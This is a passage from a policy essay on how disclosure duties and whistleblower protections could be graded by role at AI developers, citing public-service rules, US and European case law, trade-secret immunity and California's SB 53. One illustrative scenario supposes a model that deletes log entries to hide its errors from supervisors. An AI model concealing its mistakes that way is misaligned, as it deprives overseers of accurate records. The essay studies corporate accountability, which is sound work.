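The Welsh Government (2022) describes the groups as a blanket application of this "sensitivity" test, even though the code defines them by grade. Grade is a shortcut that saves a department from assessing what harm each of thousands of people could do by speaking. The Welsh Government also attaches conditions where a flat refusal would go too far. For example, it might let someone canvass anonymously by telephone but not door to door, and applicants in sensitive posts may choose to move to other duties. A company that borrowed the shortcut would need similar exceptions,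 reasons and appeals, or it would silence people whose speech does no harm.

The comparison with AI developers is limited, because civil servants stay out of politics so that the public can trust them to serve whichever party wins, and a researcher at Anthropic has no such duty of neutrality. A company also could not copy the Hatch Act in California, where OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta have their headquarters, because section 1101 of the state's Labor Code forbids employers to control their employees' political activities. A rule that kept senior researchers from supporting an AI bill could well be illegal there. Graded limits would have to apply to confidential safety information and statements made on the company's behalf.

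### Former officials

Section 207 of the US federal criminal code also sets restrictions by seniority on what officials may do after they leave government. Officials of any rank who worked personally and substantially on a particular matter, such as a contract or a lawsuit, may never represent someone else before the government on that matter. Senior officials also may not lobby their former department on any official matter for one year after leaving. For the most senior officials, including cabinet secretaries, this ban lasts two years and also covers lobbying top officials in other departments.

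The 2016 British code also graded restrictions by seniority. Civil servants below the senior grades normally needed approval for a new job only in the first year after leaving, and only if there was a specific reason for concern, such as having regulated the new employer. Permanent secretaries, who head departments, normally had to wait at least three months before taking any outside job and could not lobby the government for two years. In some cases, the government could pay people while they waited.

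These cooling-off periods restrict lobbying and new jobs but leave people free to criticise. A retired defence secretary may denounce the government's policy the day after leaving office. An AI developer might reasonably ask a departing chief scientist not to advise investors for a few months, ideally on full pay. A cooling-off period for safety warnings would be a bad idea, because a warning about a particular model may be useless six months later. Delay could also make a warning less noticed, since Jacob Coxon's post about Anthropic got much of its attention because he had just resigned.

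### How courts weigh a speaker's rank

In *Pickering v. Board of Education* (1968), the US Supreme Court ruled for a teacher whom an Illinois school board had dismissed for writing to a local newspaper about how it raised and spent money. The Court weighed his interest in commenting, as a citizen, on a matter of public concern against the board's interest, as a public employer, in running an efficient service. He won even though his letter contained errors, because he did not work closely with the people he had criticised and the board could easily have published the correct figures. But the Court noted that some posts might require so much confidentiality that even a true statement could justify dismissal.

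In *Rankin v. McPherson* (1987), the Court made rank and role part of this balance. Ardith McPherson, a clerk in a Texas constable's office, heard on the radio that someone had shot President Reagan. She told a colleague that if anyone tried again, she hoped they would get him, and the constable fired her. The Court ruled 5–4 in her favor. It held that how careful employees must be about what they say depends on the "authority and public accountability the employee's role entails". McPherson had no confidential, policymaking or public-facing role, so her remark could do little harm to the office. A chief deputy who said the same thing at a press conference would probably have lost.

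*United States v. National Treasury Employees Union* (1995) concerned a law that barred almost all federal employees from accepting payment for a speech or an article, even one unrelated to their jobs. Among those affected was a postal worker who lectured on the Quaker religion. The Court said that a rule deterring so many people before they had spoken needed a stronger justification than the dismissal of a single employee, and it found no evidence that payments to lower-ranking staff had caused a problem. It struck down the ban for executive-branch employees below a certain grade and left it in place for those above. By the same reasoning, the risk that a vice-president at an AI developer could move markets or give away strategy does not justify restricting a few thousand engineers.

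Richard Ceballos, a deputy district attorney in Los Angeles, wrote a memo telling his superiors that a police affidavit contained serious misstatements, and said they punished him for it. In *Garcetti v. Ceballos* (2006), the Supreme Court held that the First Amendment does not protect what public employees say as part of their official duties, because they are not speaking as citizens. Ceballos might have had a better claim if he had written to a newspaper. In dissent, Justice Stevens called it perverse to give employees a reason to voice concerns publicly before talking to their superiors.

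None of these rulings binds OpenAI or Anthropic. The First Amendment limits only what governments may do, so it does not stop a private company from dismissing an engineer over a post. Connecticut is a rare exception because a state statute gives private employees similar protection, but none of the largest developers has its headquarters there.

*Pickering* is still a useful guide for writing company policy, though one of its reasons supports stricter rules. The school board could correct Pickering's mistakes because its finances were public. If an AI researcher misdescribes an unpublished test, the company may have to choose between letting the mistake stand and releasing confidential results to refute it. People with access to such results, whatever their rank, owe more care than a teacher commenting on a public budget.

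### Supervisors, executives and lawyers

Several US laws that apply to private employers already grade people by role. The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over pay or working conditions, with or without a union, but Congress excluded supervisors in 1947. A supervisor is anyone who uses independent judgement to hire, dismiss, discipline, assign or responsibly direct others on the employer's behalf, whatever their job title. Engineers who complain together that the company gives them too little time to test models safely may have some protection, but a team lead who joins them generally has none. The National Labor Relations Board's 2023 decision against non-disparagement clauses in severance agreements rests on the same act, so it does little for supervisors either.

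The act also may not protect engineers who warn about danger to the public, because it covers complaints about their own working conditions. It gives supervisors less freedom than other employees, because Congress wanted employers to have loyal managers, but it doesn't give them a duty to report anything.

Securities law assigns some duties by seniority. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 required the chief executive and chief financial officer of every listed company, but not junior accountants, to certify each quarterly and annual report personally. They must state that, to their knowledge, the report contains no material falsehood or misleading omission, and that they have told the auditors and the board's audit committee about any fraud involving management. Someone who wilfully signs a false certificate can go to prison for up to 20 years.

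Prosecutors have found knowledge hard to prove. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial for knowingly certifying false financial reports. Five of the company's former finance chiefs had pleaded guilty over a fraud of about $2.7 billion. Scrushy said they had deceived him, and a jury acquitted him in 2005. Requiring an executive to sign personally makes it harder for him to blame the system, but he can still blame subordinates.

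The Securities and Exchange Commission's rules for lawyers may be the clearest precedent for grading duties by seniority. A lawyer who works on a listed company's securities matters and sees evidence of a serious violation must report it to the chief legal officer. If she gets no appropriate response, she must go to the audit committee or another group of independent directors. A junior lawyer meets the duty by telling her supervising lawyer, who must then report it further up. Lawyers may also tell the commission without the client's consent in some cases, but they don't have to.

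British banking rules require senior managers to disclose anything that regulators would reasonably expect to be told about, even if nobody asks. Ordinary bank staff only have to be open and cooperative with regulators.

OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so their directors must also make a good-faith effort to set up a system that brings serious risks to the board's attention, and to respond to what it shows. The state's Supreme Court applied this duty to product safety in *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), after listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people and a shareholder alleged that the board had no process for monitoring food safety. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, a Delaware court held that officers have a similar duty within their own areas and must report warning signs upwards. Normally only shareholders can enforce these duties, and the standard of proof is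 high.

### What AI developers already have

OpenAI varies its internal reporting duties only slightly by role. It asks ordinary staff to raise concerns but expects managers to "promptly escalate issues" through the proper channels. Outsourced staff should take a concern to their own employer first unless it involves OpenAI employees or is an emergency. The policy sets no penalty for a manager who fails to escalate a concern. It also sets no deadline, so it is not easy to show that a manager failed to act promptly.

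California's SB 53 limits its protections by role, covering only staff responsible for critical safety risks. OnLabor points out that it is unclear which employees fit that description. SB 1047, an earlier California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, came closer to the Sarbanes-Oxley model. It would have required a developer to send the Attorney General an annual statement of compliance signed by its chief technology officer or someone more senior.

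Anthropic limits some disclosures by subject. In the autumn of 2026, it announced that staff from the evaluator METR would have employee-like access and told its own employees to share information with them except in categories such as model architectures, according to the Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*. An engineer can apply such a limit without deciding whether she counts as senior.

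Google DeepMind gave some British researchers contracts that are close to the opposite of a graded scheme. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* describes a clause that bars them from criticising the company for life. It came to light in October 2026, when Sofia Liguori, a research engineer, told the BBC why she had resigned. Andreas Kirsch, a senior research scientist who had also just left, posted the wording and said it made no exception for protected disclosures. A Google executive then told staff that the company would not enforce the clause against people who leave. Google also dropped the post-employment part for new hires, but existing contracts have not changed.

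The clause could not block a protected disclosure under British law, but IBTimes UK reports that one employee expected it to intimidate colleagues even if no court would enforce it. Under graded duties, Google could not impose such a clause on a research engineer, because a research engineer doesn't speak for the company.

### One missing test result

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model hides its mistakes from the people who supervise it. In 9 of 150 runs, the model deletes log entries that would have revealed an error. The engineer who ran the test sends the result to the safety lead, who includes it in the draft safety report. An executive edits the draft before the launch. The published version omits the result and states that the company found no attempts to evade oversight.

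The engineer notices the omission on launch day. She doesn't know who removed the result, or why. Perhaps the result came from an early version that the company never released, or a colleague found a bug in the test. The table shows how a graded scheme might work for her and the three people above her. The deadlines are illustrative.

| | Must | May | May not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Junior engineer | Keep her records and answer an investigator truthfully | Ask the safety lead, or go directly to the board's safety committee or a regulator; say publicly that she disagrees with the report's conclusion; reveal the omission publicly if these routes fail | Publish instructions for making the model delete its logs |
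| Safety lead | Object to the executive in writing within two working days; tell the board committee if the report is still wrong after five more | Go to a regulator at any time; go public on the same terms as the engineer | Approve the report or vouch for it in public; order the engineer to drop the matter |
| Executive | Find out what happened; correct the report or explain in writing why it needs no correction; tell the board committee either way | Argue that the result was unimportant; go to a regulator at any time; go public if the board and the regulator both fail to act | Repeat the misleading conclusion; try to find out who complained; brief favoured investors |
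| Director | Obtain the full result; hear the safety lead without the executive present; make sure the board records its decision and corrects a misleading report; tell the regulator if the board refuses | Hire an outside expert; resign and say that she disagreed with the board over safety | Release technical details on her own; leave the decision to the executive who edited the report |

The engineer has few duties because she has little power and may know only some of the facts. If she asks the safety lead and learns that the result came from an unreleased version, the matter could end that afternoon, though a sentence in the report would have prevented the confusion. The safety lead has less choice. She knows that the draft contained the result, and if the executive calls it unimportant and she disagrees, she must go to the board committee. The executive can't reasonably treat this as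 a personal attack, since the rules require the safety lead to do it.

The director's duty to tell a regulator goes well beyond current American practice. Directors normally owe their company confidentiality, and colleagues will be less frank with a director who may have to report them. But the duty arises only after the board has seen the full result and chosen to leave a misleading report uncorrected, which should be very rare. The duty would need statutory backing, because a company cannot be relied on to enforce it against its own board.

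Existing law protects some people with duties under this scheme better than others. If the omission made the report materially misleading about a catastrophic risk, California's two whistleblower laws would together protect the safety lead and the engineer when they told the state's Attorney General. Both laws protect employees, so they usually wouldn't cover an outside director, whereas the EU's Whistleblower Directive expressly covers non-executive directors. It makes little sense to give outside directors the heaviest duty without protecting them for carrying it out.

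### Rank is a poor guide to access

A developer's head of marketing may rank three levels above a security engineer who can read every model's test logs. Rules based on rank alone would require the head of marketing to report dangers she never sees and exempt the engineer who sees them. The three researchers whom OpenAI dismissed in October 2026 were not executives, but *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, by thezvi, quotes an observer who considered them central to the company's biggest recent safety efforts.

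Some public-service rules already depend on a person's post or involvement rather than on seniority. A Fast Stream trainee in Britain faces the same political restrictions as a senior official, and a former US official's lifetime ban depends on personal involvement in the matter. A developer could likewise attach duties to listed posts and kinds of access. For example, anyone who approves a safety report would have to correct any errors in it, and anyone who runs a test on the agreed list would have to record the result where the safety lead and the board can see it.

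But a company that decides which posts are sensitive could include nearly all of them. Model developers give many staff access to valuable secrets, and a cautious legal department could easily justify including each post. The scheme should therefore use separate tests for duties to report and limits on opinion. Duties to report can depend on access, since a wide duty to report does the public no harm. Limits on opinion should apply only to people whom outsiders would reasonably take to speak for the company. Those people are much easier to list, and the company could publish the list of posts and let staff appeal against inclusion, as British civil servants can when a department refuses them permission.

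### Staff whose job is to report

A safety lead who tells an executive that a report is misleading may only be doing her job. *Garcetti* shows what can happen when the law withholds protection for this reason, and some courts have reached similar results for private employers. In *McKenzie v. Renberg's* (1996), a federal appeals court ruled against a personnel director who lost her job about two weeks after warning her company that it might be breaking overtime law. The court reasoned that checking compliance was her job and that she had never stepped outside that role to oppose the company. Another appeals court refused in 2015 to apply this reasoning to complaints of discrimination, so the outcome can depend on which statute a worker relies on and where she sues.

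A graded scheme could make this worse. The more clearly a policy states that reporting is part of the safety lead's job, the more easily an employer can argue that a particular report was routine work. A manager could then fire her for being difficult in launch meetings and deny that she was ever a whistleblower.

Legislators can prevent this with one sentence, as California's did in its general whistleblower law. Congress has been less consistent in protecting federal employees. In 2012 it protected disclosures they make in the normal course of their work, but required them to prove that the agency had acted in reprisal. It later limited this extra burden to employees whose main job is to investigate and disclose wrongdoing. A similar rule for AI developers would put the heavier burden on the people most likely to find a dangerous flaw.

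Connecticut's Supreme Court took a middle position in *Trusz v. UBS Realty Investors* (2015). Richard Trusz, who headed a valuation unit, said UBS had dismissed him for telling managers about errors in its property valuations. The court held that the state constitution, which the Connecticut statute extends to private employees, can protect speech made as part of the job when it concerns serious wrongdoing or threats to health and safety. The rule does not cover everyday disagreements. An AI developer could adopt the same rule, which would protect the safety lead's note about the missing result but not an argument about which benchmark to run first.

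Tomek Korbak, one of three safety researchers fired by OpenAI, wrote that the company said it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, according to the Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026). METR was investigating the Hugging Face incident at OpenAI's invitation, and Korbak said that talking to it was his job. OpenAI's claim that he and his two colleagues mishandled sensitive information could also be true, because a person whose job is to share information can still share the wrong thing or use a forbidden channel. A company that gives an employee such a job should specify in writing which recipients, subjects and channels it covers, and keep the record. A dispute like this one would then depend on a document that an outsider could check.

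### Silence at the top

Stricter limits on senior staff would fall on the people who know most about a company's decisions. In July 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier" alongside ordinary employees, according to Notebookcheck's *OpenAI and Anthropic staff ask Washington to slow AI down*. If senior staff had been unable to sign, the statement would have looked much more like a protest by junior staff. Evan Hubinger's post that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence was likewise informative because he leads the team that would have to produce one.

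The British rule on political controversy is easier to defend than a corporate version would be, because it stops senior officials from praising the government's policy at a rally as well as from attacking it. AI executives praise their products all the time, and no developer will forbid that. A rule that lets them reassure the public but not warn it is a non-disparagement agreement for a smaller group, and possibly a more harmful one, since people give more weight to what executives say.

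A duty to be accurate is a better limit on executives than a general ban on public comment. An executive should not describe a model's safety in public while leaving out results that she knows count against her description. She should make clear whether she is speaking for the company, and give the board a chance to correct an error before she reveals confidential details. If Anthropic completes its stock-market listing, securities rules will also forbid its senior officials to give important unpublished information to selected investors. That restriction will not apply to an ordinary engineer unless she regularly deals with investors. These limits are milder than a ban, but they address the harms that an executive is unusually able to cause.

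Duties that depend on knowledge also give people a reason to avoid knowing. The executive who edited the safety report might tell his team to discuss bad results only by telephone, or ask for a summary that leaves them out. A graded scheme should therefore hold him responsible for what he would have learned by reading the tests the report is supposed to describe. It should also require the safety lead to put her objection in writing and copy it to the board committee if he doesn't answer. He could then no longer claim that nobody had told him about the nine deleted logs, though he could still argue that they were unimportant.

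## Which documents and details staff may disclose

A safety complaint is much harder to dismiss when documents support it. Without them, an executive who left a bad result out of a safety report can claim that the result never existed, or that the engineer who complains about it misread the data. If the engineer has only her memory, a journalist may not print her story and an official may not open a case. In 2021 Frances Haugen, a former product manager at Facebook, gave the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) thousands of pages of the company's internal research, which also reached Congress and the press. Facebook complained that she had picked them selectively, but it couldn't deny that the research existed.

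A document that supports a safety warning usually contains other information too. The file on a failed test may describe how the company built the model, name the people who took part, and reproduce the model's dangerous answers in full. Staff and companies also disagree about which parts are sensitive. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a researcher whom OpenAI dismissed in 2024 over an alleged leak, said he had shown three outside researchers a document on safety preparations after removing anything sensitive. By his account, OpenAI objected to a line about planning for human-level AI by 2027 or 2028, which he didn't consider secret.

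### From opening a file to publishing it

The legal risk depends on what a worker does with a file as well as what is in it. Opening it in the course of her job is almost always safe. In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court held that people entitled to open a file do not break the main federal computer-crime law by opening it for a forbidden purpose. An engineer who borrows a colleague's password to reach a restricted folder can't rely on that ruling.

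Copying is riskier because the offence of stealing trade secrets, in the U.S. Code's *Title 18—Crimes and Criminal Procedure*, covers unauthorised copying and downloading, and can apply even if the copy never leaves the building. But the offender must intend to benefit someone other than the owner economically, and an engineer who copies a test log to show a regulator normally has no such intention. The harsher offence of economic espionage requires no economic motive, and covers anyone who knowingly communicates a trade secret without authorisation, knowing that this will benefit a foreign government. Someone who posted a model's weights online as a protest might well meet that definition, and could go to prison for up to 15 years.

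Taking a copy out of the company's systems usually breaks the employer's own rules as well. OpenAI's current policy lists this as theft "unless protected by law", so an engineer who emails a log to herself has to know what the law protects. The 2024 policy was clearer, because OpenAI stated that it did not prohibit staff from giving government agencies "documents or other information". The 2026 version's promise about outside reporting does not mention documents. OpenAI may not have meant to narrow its promise, but it should restore the old wording.

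A worker who gives a copy of a confidential document to a lawyer or a regulator has much more legal protection than one who publishes it. In the United States, much of that protection comes from an exception to trade-secret law.

### What the trade-secret immunity covers

Section 1833(b), added in 2016, gives workers immunity for disclosing trade secrets in confidence to officials or lawyers solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. The immunity covers contractors and consultants as well as employees. A worker who sues over retaliation may also use the trade secret in her case if she keeps it out of public filings.

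Katyal (2019), in *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that the main strength of this arrangement is its trusted intermediaries. Officials have a legal duty to protect trade secrets and lawyers have a professional one, so they can examine a secret without revealing it to competitors. She also points out that the phrase "violation of law" is broad. It arguably includes breaches of the federal ban on deceptive business practices, which a developer might commit by telling customers that a model had passed a test it had failed. An engineer whose company has made no claims about the danger would find it harder to name a law the company had broken. Wilson and colleagues therefore want Congress to extend the immunity to information about significant risks to public welfare, whether or not anyone has broken a law.

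The immunity has other gaps. It protects workers only from liability under trade-secret law, so an employer can still sue for breach of a confidentiality agreement, although courts may refuse to enforce the agreement against a report to the authorities. It doesn't excuse unlawful access to the material. It allows disclosure to officials and lawyers, but Katyal accepts that it does not clearly cover experts the lawyers might hire, and few employment lawyers can tell from a test log whether a model is dangerous. Congress could fix this by covering experts who work for the lawyer under a duty of confidence.

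The immunity's requirement that documents be disclosed "solely" to report a violation can also be hard to meet early in a lawsuit. In 2016, a director at the insurer Unum left his office with boxes of company papers and gave documents to his lawyer. When Unum sued, he claimed the immunity. In *Unum Group v. Loftus*, a federal judge refused to dismiss the case at that stage because the court did not yet know what he had taken or whether he would use it only to report a violation. The judge also ordered him to give up the documents. A worker who claims the immunity may eventually win but may still have to defend a lawsuit.

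Employers must mention the immunity in any contract that governs confidential information, or refer there to a policy that explains how to report violations. An employer that does neither cannot recover extra damages or legal fees from a worker it did not notify. According to the Whistleblowers Blog, lawyers for the people who complained to the SEC about OpenAI's agreements said the agreements might violate this section too. The section sets no fine for leaving out the notice, but the omission still matters to staff. In a survey that Wilson and colleagues quote, one AI employee said that using government channels would have breached confidentiality agreements the employee had signed.

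### When workers take papers

American courts have often ruled on whether an employer may punish a worker for taking documents to prove a complaint. The best-known cases are about discrimination, but their reasoning would probably influence a case about AI safety.

Kathleen Niswander, an employee of the Cincinnati Insurance Company, had joined a lawsuit over equal pay. When her lawyers asked for relevant documents, she sent them customers' claim files, which had nothing to do with pay, to remind herself of incidents she regarded as retaliation. The company fired her for breaching its privacy policy. In a 2008 opinion by Judge Gilman, a federal appeals court considered how far the law protects employees who pass on confidential documents in this way.

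Employer Law Report's *Sixth Circuit Applies Balancing Test in Retaliation Case* (2008) explains that the court asked whether Niswander had acted reasonably in the circumstances when she handed over documents. The court considered six factors, which were how she had obtained the documents, who received them, what they contained, why she had handed them over, what the privacy policy covered, and whether she could have preserved the evidence without violating that policy. She had obtained the files honestly and shown them only to her lawyers, but she lost because they contained customers' private details and she could have written notes from memory instead.

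Joyce Quinlan, a senior human-resources manager at the engineering company Curtiss-Wright, believed it had promoted a less qualified man over her because of her sex. She copied more than 1,800 pages and gave them to her lawyer, according to Littler (2010), a law firm that represents employers. Many pages contained colleagues' salaries and social security numbers. The company dismissed her after her lawyer used one of the documents, the man's performance review, to question a witness. In 2010 New Jersey's Supreme Court upheld the jury's verdict in her favour, including punitive damages.

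The New Jersey court's seven factors resemble those in Niswander's case. Wilentz's *What Can Employers Do About Document Theft?* (2018) notes that the first favours an employee who came across a document in her normal work and counts against one who snooped around the office. Another factor is why she copied the document when she could have described it and let her lawyer demand it through the court. Fear that her manager would delete a test log would be a good reason for an engineer to copy it.

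The court also distinguished between taking the documents and using them. According to Fisher Phillips' *When Is It Okay for an Employee to Steal Trade Secrets*, Curtiss-Wright could have dismissed Quinlan for taking the documents, but not for using them in her claim. Justice Albin, who dissented because he was worried about rewarding theft, called this a "hair-splitting distinction". It is also a problem for workers, because an employer will nearly always say that it objected to the taking, and the worker will then need a jury to find otherwise.

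The ruling does not prevent prosecution either. Ivonne Saavedra took hundreds of documents from a New Jersey school board to support her claims of discrimination and retaliation. Some contained children's medical and financial information, according to Seyfarth, another law firm. A grand jury indicted her for theft and official misconduct. In 2015 the state's Supreme Court let the case go ahead, but said she could argue at trial that she had honestly believed she was entitled to the documents.

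*Cafasso v. General Dynamics C4 Systems* (2011) may be the most relevant decision for OpenAI or Anthropic staff, because it comes from the federal appeals court that covers California. Mary Cafasso suspected her company of defrauding the government and copied almost 11 gigabytes of its files before she lost her job. The court held that she had breached her confidentiality agreement. It left open whether public policy might excuse a worker who took only what she reasonably needed to show the fraud, but refused to excuse copying on that scale. An engineer who downloads a whole project folder because she has no time to sort it would have the same problem.

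### Article 21 and the Strasbourg cases

European law gives more protection to workers who disclose documents. Under Article 21 of the EU's Whistleblower Directive, a worker whose report meets the Directive's conditions does not breach any restriction on disclosure if she had reasonable grounds to believe the disclosure was necessary to reveal a breach of EU law. This protection covers trade secrets, and it extends to public disclosures that satisfy the Directive's last-resort test. An engineer in Paris could therefore sometimes publish a trade secret lawfully, whereas the American immunity never covers publication.

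Article 21 also protects how she obtained the information, unless obtaining it was itself a crime. The Directive's preamble extends this protection to workers who copy documents or remove them from the premises in breach of a contract, and to those who open a colleague's emails or files that they don't normally use at work. Hacking and physical trespass remain matters for national criminal law. Quinlan's copying would probably have been lawful under Article 21 if her complaint had concerned a breach that the Directive covers.

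The main limit is necessity, as the preamble excludes information that the worker had no good reason to think she needed to reveal. If two pages of a test file prove that a developer hid a serious risk, Article 21 may not protect her for disclosing the other 300. The article also does not override national rules on classified information, which could matter if a government classified the results of a weapons-related test. Authorities that receive trade secrets may use or disclose them only as needed to follow up the report.

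The European Court of Human Rights has developed a separate test under the right to freedom of expression. In *Guja v. Moldova* (2008), the Prosecutor General's Office had dismissed the head of its press department for giving a newspaper two letters, one of which suggested that a senior politician was interfering in a case against police officers. The court considered whether he had another effective channel, whether the letters were genuine, and how strong the public interest was. It also weighed the damage to the office, his motives and the severity of the punishment. He won on every point, but the case was fairly easy because the letters contained no technical secrets and mainly embarrassed the people who wrote them.

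In *Halet v. Luxembourg* (2023), the European Court of Human Rights ruled 12 to 5 for Raphaël Halet, an employee of the accounting firm PwC who gave a journalist 14 corporate tax returns and two covering letters. Luxembourg's courts had fined him €1,000, partly because his documents added little to an earlier leak by another employee, which had exposed the firm's tax arrangements for its clients. The European court found that the public interest in the documents outweighed the harm to PwC and its clients. It also accepted that disclosures may serve the public interest when they concern conduct that is lawful but reprehensible, or a matter of serious public debate.

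The last point could help AI staff in Europe more than the Directive does, since many of the dangers they worry about involve no breach of the law. The court in *Halet* also recognised that documents can add to a debate even when the public already knows the general story. But the European Convention on Human Rights binds governments, so an engineer would have to rely on it in a national court and perhaps then bring a case against her own country in Strasbourg. Halet won more than ten years after he handed over the tax returns.

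### Lessons from secret government work

Under the Intelligence Community Whistleblower Protection Act of 1998, staff and contractors of US intelligence agencies can send Congress a classified complaint about an "urgent concern" through an inspector general. The inspector general has 14 days to decide whether the complaint appears credible and pass it to the head of the agency, who has seven days to forward it to the intelligence committees. If the inspector general does not pass it on, the worker may go to the committees directly, but must first notify the agency head and follow instructions for protecting the classified information.

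In 2019 an intelligence officer used this channel to complain about President Trump's call with the president of Ukraine. The inspector general found the complaint urgent and credible, but the acting Director of National Intelligence withheld it from Congress after Justice Department lawyers advised that it did not meet the legal definition of an "urgent concern". The inspector general then told the committees that the complaint existed, without revealing its contents, and Congress received it after weeks of pressure. Trump dismissed the inspector general the following April. The 1998 act did not ban retaliation. Congress has since added a ban, but workers must mostly enforce it through the executive branch instead of the courts.

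An AI rule could copy the use of cleared recipients, since that channel kept the secrets safe, but nobody whom a complaint might embarrass should be able to stop it. Telling people that a complaint exists, even if they haven't seen it, is also worth copying. A developer's staff could have an unconditional right to tell a regulator that they filed a safety report, when they filed it and whether anyone answered, because none of that reveals anything about the model.

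In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) propose that countries could check each other's compliance with AI agreements partly through narrow, confidential whistleblower programmes that would keep models, data and code protected. These programmes could start sooner than most technical checks, but their effectiveness would depend on how many people were hiding the violation and how loyal they were.

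Intelligence agencies also review what current and former staff want to publish. Frank Snepp, a former CIA officer, published a book about the fall of Saigon without submitting it for review. In *Snepp v. United States* (1980), the Supreme Court let the government take his profits, even though the government had conceded for the purposes of the case that the book contained no classified information. Review can prevent careless leaks, and approval tells authors that they may publish, but the process also lets agencies delay their critics.

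The memoir of John Bolton, Trump's former national security adviser, shows how prepublication review can go wrong. A career official reviewed it for about four months in 2020 and concluded that, after revisions, it contained no classified information. The White House then had a political appointee review it again, and the government sued to stop publication shortly before the book came out. The career official later alleged, through her lawyer, that political appointees had interfered with the review.

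A developer that reviewed its own staff's warnings would have the same conflict of interest, and a financial stake as well. An outside review might still help an engineer who wanted to write about a danger without revealing a secret, if the reviewer had to finish within, say, ten working days and could object only to named trade secrets or information hazards. If the reviewer missed the deadline, the engineer could treat that as consent, unless the text contained instructions for causing serious harm.

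### Sorting an AI developer's material

Companies have an incentive to label too much information secret. Katyal observes that outsiders often cannot tell whether software qualifies as a trade secret without seeing it, so companies can assert that it does. Wilson and colleagues distinguish a developer's testing method, which may be a trade secret, from a finding that its model poses a substantial risk, which may not be. The same test file can contain both the method and the finding.

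The table suggests what staff could properly disclose to each recipient if the information bears on a serious safety concern. It is stricter than European law in some places and more permissive than American law in others. The last column applies only to workers who have already met any conditions for going public.

| Material | Board or internal reviewer | Regulator | Public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights | Supervised access on company systems | Inspection on company systems; no copy from staff | The fact that someone stole or mishandled them |
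| Architecture and training methods | Everything relevant | Whatever is needed to judge the danger, in confidence | A general description, such as that a new design is harder to monitor |
| Security flaws | Full details, for those who can fix them | Full details, through a secure channel | The existence of a serious flaw, normally after repair |
| Dangerous biological detail | Full details for qualified specialists; a summary for others | The same | The type of danger, without a method |
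| Test results | Full results | Full results, without hazardous answers unless a specialist needs them | The result, the test conditions and what the company claimed |
| Internal messages | Messages that bear on the concern | The same, with names where responsibility matters | The substance of a decision, without private remarks |
| Safety decisions | The full record | The full record | What the company decided, when and on what evidence |

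Staff should almost never hand over model weights. Weights prove very little by themselves, anyone who obtains them can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and a regulator that wants to test the model can require access. Dangerous biological detail needs similar care even when the recipient is honest. Section 1833(b) allows a worker to disclose a trade secret to their own lawyer, but an ordinary law office is not secure enough to store instructions for growing a virus.

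Test results are the hardest to classify. A score reveals little about how to build a model, and outsiders need it to judge the company's claims. But if a model is already on sale, criminals who read that it is unusually good at finding flaws in hospital software will know which model to try. The worker should normally give the developer or a regulator time to fix the safeguards before she publishes such a result. If the company has not yet released the model, publishing is less risky in this way and may do more good.

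Anthropic has its own list of subjects to withhold from evaluators, but a list doesn't help much when one file mixes several kinds of material. Developers could avoid this by recording each dangerous-capability test in two files, one with the purpose, conditions, scores and conclusions, and the other with the prompts, hazardous answers and technical notes. An engineer could then disclose the first file without editing it.

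California's SB 53 lets developers redact trade secrets and security-sensitive details from the safety documents it requires them to publish. They must describe what they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted text for five years. An engineer who believes a redaction hides a danger can tell the Attorney General which passage to ask for, without copying it. The act also exempts covered employees' reports from California's public-records law, so a newspaper could not obtain such a report through a public-records request.

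### One suppressed evaluation, reported three ways

Suppose a developer tests whether a new model can help untrained volunteers with laboratory work that could contribute to a biological weapon. In 14 of 80 attempts, the model corrects a mistake that would have stopped the volunteer. The company leaves the test out of its published safety report and states there that it found no meaningful help of this kind. The 600-page internal file contains a two-page summary, every prompt and answer, notes on the model's training, the volunteers' names, and a discussion in which a manager decides to omit the result. The engineer who ran the test works on the safety team in San Francisco.

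She could describe the file without copying it, in a one-page letter to the Attorney General that gives the date and purpose of the test, the result, the claim in the published report, and the place where the company stores the file. A materially false statement about catastrophic risk would violate SB 53, so she can name a law that the company may have broken. Because she would have copied nothing, the company would have little to accuse her of. It could still call the test invalid or alter the file before anyone asks for it. To make any alteration detectable, she can record the file's hash, a short string that a computer calculates from the file's contents. The hash reveals nothing useful about the test, but if the file later produces a different one, investigators will know to ask who changed it and why.

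She could add **a redacted extract** containing the summary and the manager's discussion, without the volunteers' names or any biological or training details. This is much stronger evidence because it shows that someone knew about the result and chose to omit it. A court using the factors from Quinlan's case would ask why she hadn't just described the documents, so she should write down any reason to fear that the company would delete them. She also has to delete the redacted text itself, since a black box drawn over it in a PDF may leave it readable. She should include the whole discussion of the decision. If the next message explained that the volunteers had used the wrong version of the model, leaving it out would mislead the regulator and damage her credibility.

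She would do best to consult a lawyer before copying the extract. If it contains trade secrets, section 1833(b) lets her show them to the lawyer in confidence to investigate the suspected violation. The lawyer can then send the extract to the Attorney General's office and ask how to submit anything more sensitive.

Disclosing the full 600-page file would let a specialist check whether the 14 successes were real, which neither the description nor the extract can do. But most of those pages have nothing to do with the manager's decision, and *Cafasso* suggests that a court might not excuse the employee for taking them all. Sending the file by ordinary email could also spread the information that made the result alarming. The Attorney General should use legal powers to get the file from the company and have qualified people examine it on a secure system. If the employee had strong evidence that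 the company was about to destroy the file, there would be a case for preserving a copy, but she should ask her lawyer and the authority how to do so safely.

If the Attorney General does nothing and she decides to go public, the description contains most of what readers need. She could leave out the type of laboratory work and the mistakes the model corrected. In Paris, Article 21 might also protect her for publishing the extract if her case met the Directive's conditions for going public. In San Francisco, she would have no comparable protection even for the description, and a newspaper would probably ask to see the extract before publishing.

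## What staff may tell outside evaluators

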